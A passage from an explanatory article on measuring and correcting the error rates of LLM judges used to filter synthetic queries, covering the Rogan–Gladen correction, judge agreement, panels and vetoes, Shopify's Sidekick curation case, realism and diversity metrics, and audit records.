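|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70% | 60–80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 88–92% |
| Defective share of all queries | 20% | 17–23% |
| Defective share of the retained set | 7.7% | 4–11% |

Sensitivity is the least certain estimate because it depends heavily on the 15 defective queries in the retained sample. Halving its uncertainty range would take about four times as many labels. Planting defects, for instance by adding a conflicting date to sound queries, provides more examples with less labeling, but a judge may detect planted defects more easily than accidental ones.

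A developer who knows both rates can estimate the defect rate of a later batch without labelling it. The judge's rejections consist of the defective queries it caught and the sound ones it wrongly rejected:

$$r = s\,d + (1-c)(1-d)$$

Here $r$ is the rejection rate, $d$ the true defect rate, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity. Solving for $d$ gives

$$\text{true defect rate} = \frac{\text{rejection rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

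With a rejection rate of 22%, the formula gives (0.22 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.12 / 0.6 = 20%, which matches the example. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for imperfect screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges.

The result is only as good as the two error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give its approximate variance, which in the notation used here is

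$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat d) \approx \frac{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n} + \dfrac{d^2 s(1-s)}{m_d} + \dfrac{(1-d)^2 c(1-c)}{m_s}}{(s+c-1)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of queries in the new batch, and $m_d$ and $m_s$ are the numbers of defective and sound queries with human labels. Suppose the labels come from a simple random sample of 400 queries in an earlier batch, with 80 defective and 320 sound. For a new batch of 10,000 with the same rates, the margin of error is 5.7 percentage points, so the estimate runs from about 14% to 26%.

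Labelling 400 queries from the new batch and counting the defects would give a smaller margin, 3.9 points. The correction is therefore most useful when a developer cannot label every batch. Choi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they estimated how accurately models answered benchmark questions. Even if running the judge cost nothing, using one reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of 56 pairings of a judge with another model. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. About 81% of those answers were correct, so a judge that accepted everything would have been almost as accurate.

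Another method, prediction-powered inference, takes the judge's average over a whole batch and adjusts it by the average difference between human and judge labels on a random sample from that batch. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), this works even if the judge is biased, as long as the sampling is random and the human labels are good. But in the 10,000-query example, 400 labels would give a margin of 3.7 points, barely better than counting the human labels alone.

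The Rogan–Gladen correction also assumes that the error rates stay the same. If a later batch has a rejection rate of 30%, the formula gives a defect rate of 33%. But the rejection rate would also be 30% if the defect rate were still 20% and the judge now rejected 20% of sound queries instead of 10%, perhaps because the new generator writes more casually. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relies on this assumption. It measured a judge's error rates on 164 labelled pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers, then applied them to 65,704 pairs. Some of those pairs compared two human reviewers, a type missing from the labelled set, and the paper calls the assumption plausible but untested.

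The correction is least reliable for weak judges because it divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the margin of error can grow sharply when this divisor is small. For example, a judge that accepts 96% of sound queries but catches only 25% of defective ones has a divisor of 0.21. An error in the measured rejection rate then has nearly three times the effect it would have with a divisor of 0.6.

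### Why agreement between judges is not accuracy

Comparing the judge with a second model is cheaper than collecting human labels, but it measures agreement rather than accuracy. *From Procedures to Permissions* (November 2026) used GLM-5.2 to filter 4,413 records of AI agents at work and kept 2,871. To validate the judge, the researchers had GPT-6 Sol assess 100 of the records, and the two models agreed on 91. The paper takes this as support for the filter, and the result does suggest that switching to GPT-6 Sol would change few verdicts. But one of the models must have been wrong in each of the nine disagreements, and without human labels nobody knows how often both were wrong in the other 91 cases.

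High agreement between two judges can even be a bad sign, because they may be making the same errors. Suppose a second judge has the same error rates as the one in the 10,000-query example, which misses 30% of defective queries, and the filter rejects a query if either judge objects. If their errors are independent, both will miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the defective queries. If the second judge also misses 80% of the defective queries that the first one misses, both will miss 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%.

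| | Defective queries accepted | Sound queries rejected | Verdicts on which the judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 30% | 10% | – |
| Two judges, independent errors | 9% | 19% | 77% |
| Two judges, 80% of errors repeated | 24% | 12% | 94% |

The last column assumes that 20% of the queries are defective. The pair of judges that agrees more often catches fewer defects. In both pairs, adding the second judge also increases false rejections.

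Rewriting a prompt can make judges agree with one another without making them more accurate. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), researchers had a model clarify the scoring instructions for three benchmarks without using human labels. The five judges then agreed with one another more often, but no more often with people. This can happen when an instruction is clear but wrong. For example, a rule that every query must be a complete sentence would make judges agree more, but it would also remove plausible queries such as "cheap hotel in lisbon".

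### Panels and vetoes

A panel of judges is often no better than its best member. Kohli's nine models, deciding by majority vote, were 72.0% accurate on one dataset, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two others, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Giving more weight to the more accurate models helped little. One judge may therefore be enough, but a developer needs human labels to find out which judge is best.

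Asking the same model several times helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), a small Qwen model choosing the better of two responses was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

Mixing strong and weak models makes a panel's votes more independent but doesn't always improve its decisions. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier models, the panel's votes became equivalent to those of 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the larger panel's majority vote was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok. They recommend using a small set of trusted labels to choose a voting rule. On eight factuality datasets, their method for doing this chose a simple majority every time.

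Majority voting works badly if most judges are lenient. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models check AI-written feedback on students' Python programs. Most models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four models marked it invalid raised the share caught to 30.9%, while accepting 95.5% of the valid feedback.

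The veto's gain is modest for 14 judge calls per item. About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so in 10,000 items the veto would catch about 230 of the 750 invalid ones and reject about 415 of the 9,250 valid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback but also rejected 16.2% of the valid feedback. Jain and colleagues used human labels to choose the threshold of four, so a veto still requires an audit. The judges they tested are now old, and newer ones may be less lenient.

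### Shopify's curation system

The e-commerce company Shopify describes using a panel to teach its assistant, Sidekick, which requests to refuse. One part of Sidekick turns a merchant's description of a group of customers into a search. Its training data was tens of thousands of real requests it had handled successfully, so it included no refusals. If a merchant asked for customers who are doctors, which Shopify does not record, the model wrote a search that found nobody. The merchant could easily conclude that none of their customers were doctors.

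The data-labelling company Toloka helped Shopify produce about 1,200 human labels, roughly 600 for ordinary requests and 602 for requests that the model should refuse. Simply adding these to the existing data helped little, because similar requests appeared in both sets with opposite labels. Shopify then gave four frontier models, which it does not name, examples from the human-labelled set and ran them over all the training data. The models sorted problem requests into four categories:

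- the assistant needs to fetch more information first
- the request needs a feature that does not exist
- the request belongs to another part of the assistant
- the request is ambiguous

Shopify's system changed a label only if all four judges gave the same verdict for consistent reasons, and it dropped requests the judges disagreed on. Shopify preferred missing some impossible requests to teaching the model to refuse valid ones.

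Each judge matched the human labels nearly 90% of the time, with a kappa above 0.75. The model trained on the curated data had a pass rate of 0.798, compared with 0.762 when Shopify simply merged the two datasets. The original model scored 0.619, but its training data contained no refusals, so the comparison with simple merging is fairer. In a manual check, refusal accuracy was 86.3%, with a false positive rate of 4.6%.

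These results are encouraging, but they come from the company that built the system. Shopify doesn't give the number of test requests. With 500, a gap of 3.6 points could easily be chance, while with 2,000 it probably would not be. Shopify also doesn't report how many requests the panel dropped, or whether the agreement test excluded the examples in the judges' prompts. If the test included them, the kappa is too high. The comparison cannot separate the effect of requiring unanimity from the effects of the other curation steps.

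The requests in Shopify's case came from real merchants, so the judges did not have to decide whether anyone would write them. The case supports using human-labelled examples to detect impossible requests, but it provides no evidence about judging realism. Shopify plans to repeat the process with requests that merchants send to the improved model. These will keep adding new phrasing, which a loop built on synthetic queries would lack, but a kind of request that the judges disagree about could be missing from every round.

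### Checks on the whole set

Checking the overall mix of queries requires comparing them with real ones. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) built realsim, a framework for comparing simulated users with real ones. They collected about 1,000 real chatbot conversations in 16 domains, including travel planning. They then summarised each user's task, had simulated users attempt the same tasks, and compared the simulated and real conversations on eight dimensions.

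| Dimension | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Length | number of words and messages |
| Intent | what the user wants, such as a fact or a finished text |
| Feedback | praise, complaints and requests to try again |
| Emotion | joy, anger and other feelings |
| Linguistics | readability and range of vocabulary |
| Identity | personal details, such as age or family |
| Knowledge | what the user seems to know and not know |
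| Error | mistakes in grammar and spelling |

For categories such as intent, realsim uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between two sets of shares:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

Suppose 50% of real travel queries are about hotels, 30% about transport and 20% about activities, while the shares in the retained set are 70%, 20% and 10%. The distance is half of 20 + 10 + 10, or 20 points, so a fifth of the retained queries would have to change category to match the real mix.

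Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when told to play a human user, and 2,102 when given a persona suited to the task. Simulated users also tended to reveal more about themselves and to praise the chatbot more. UserLM, the simulator that Naous and colleagues trained on real conversations, was closest to real users on most measures, although its vocabulary was much narrower. UserLM may have had an advantage because some of the test conversations came from WildChat, the source of its training data.

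Some of these measurements depend on a model too. GPT-5 labelled the intents. When Liu and colleagues checked this method on 90 conversations, it found 88% of the intents that people had marked, and 77% of the intents it reported were correct. The feedback dimension needs a conversation, but the others can mostly be adapted to single queries. A developer with real queries can calculate the distances before and after filtering. If a distance grows, filtering has made the dataset less realistic on that dimension.

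*SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) offers three groups of measures for datasets of conversations with tool-using agents, including validity and fidelity. Validity is the share of examples in which the tool calls or final output accomplish what the user asked. Fidelity is similarity to real data, measured partly by the share of synthetic examples that are close in meaning to a real one and the share of real examples that are close in meaning to a synthetic one. The second share would fall if a filter removed most of the dialect queries, provided that the measure of meaning is sensitive to dialect.

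One of the diversity measures, the Vendi score, works like a count of distinct examples. It starts with a table of how similar each pair of examples is, divides the table by the number of examples, and uses its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

$$\mathrm{Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

A hundred identical queries score 1, and a hundred completely dissimilar ones score 100.

Wang and colleagues tested the measures by damaging datasets in known ways. When they replaced some tool calls or outputs with wrong ones, the validity score fell nearly in proportion. When they hid 90% of the words in a set of travel conversations and had a model fill the gaps, the Vendi score rose from 9.8 to 25.0, but almost none of the results resembled real conversations. When they filled 90% of the set with copies of one conversation, nearly every example still resembled a real one, but the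 Vendi score fell to 1.5. Tracking only the Vendi score or only the resemblance to real conversations would therefore miss one of these two problems.

In a further test, researchers tried to restore types of attraction that they had made rare in the travel data. Replacing keywords, such as "art" with "sporting", raised diversity from 0.48 to 0.65 but lowered validity from 1.0 to 0.82, because some conversations about sport still included questions about museums. Having GPT-4o-mini write new conversations raised diversity to 0.70 and kept validity at 0.99. The validity judge was a small Mistral model whose kappa with human labels was 0.61 on 100 examples. It checked only whether the assistant's actions matched the request, so a filter for synthetic queries would still need separate checks of need and existence.

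### What to record

Other people can inspect a filter only if the developer keeps what the filter removed as well as what it retained.

| Record | What others can check |
|---|---|
| Judge model and version, prompt, settings, threshold and dates | whether the filter still gives the same verdicts |
| Every generated query, with its rewrites and rejected attempts | which kinds of query the filter removed or changed |
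| The judge's full output for each query | whether its reasons support its verdicts |
| The rule for missing or unreadable verdicts | whether such queries passed by default |
| Human labels, labelling rules and sampling rates | sensitivity and specificity for each kind of query |
| Whole-set measures before and after filtering | whether filtering brought the queries closer to real ones |

The rule for handling unreadable verdicts is easy to overlook. In the study by Jain and colleagues, 9.7% of the judges' verdicts were missing or did not match the item. At that rate, a filter that accepts the affected queries by default could let almost a tenth of its input bypass the judge. When Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, accuracy rose by up to 31.7 points. But their program replaced unreadable verdicts with a default answer and did not record how often, so they could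 not tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

A new judge needs a new audit, even if it is a newer release of the same model. Yang and colleagues compared four successive MiniMax releases on several judging tasks and found no reliable improvement from one to the next. A first comparison takes little extra work because the new judge can assess the queries that humans have already labeled.

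Synthetic queries usually contain much less private information than real user logs, so a developer can often publish the rejected ones with the judge's reasons, unless the generator worked from private documents or real conversations.
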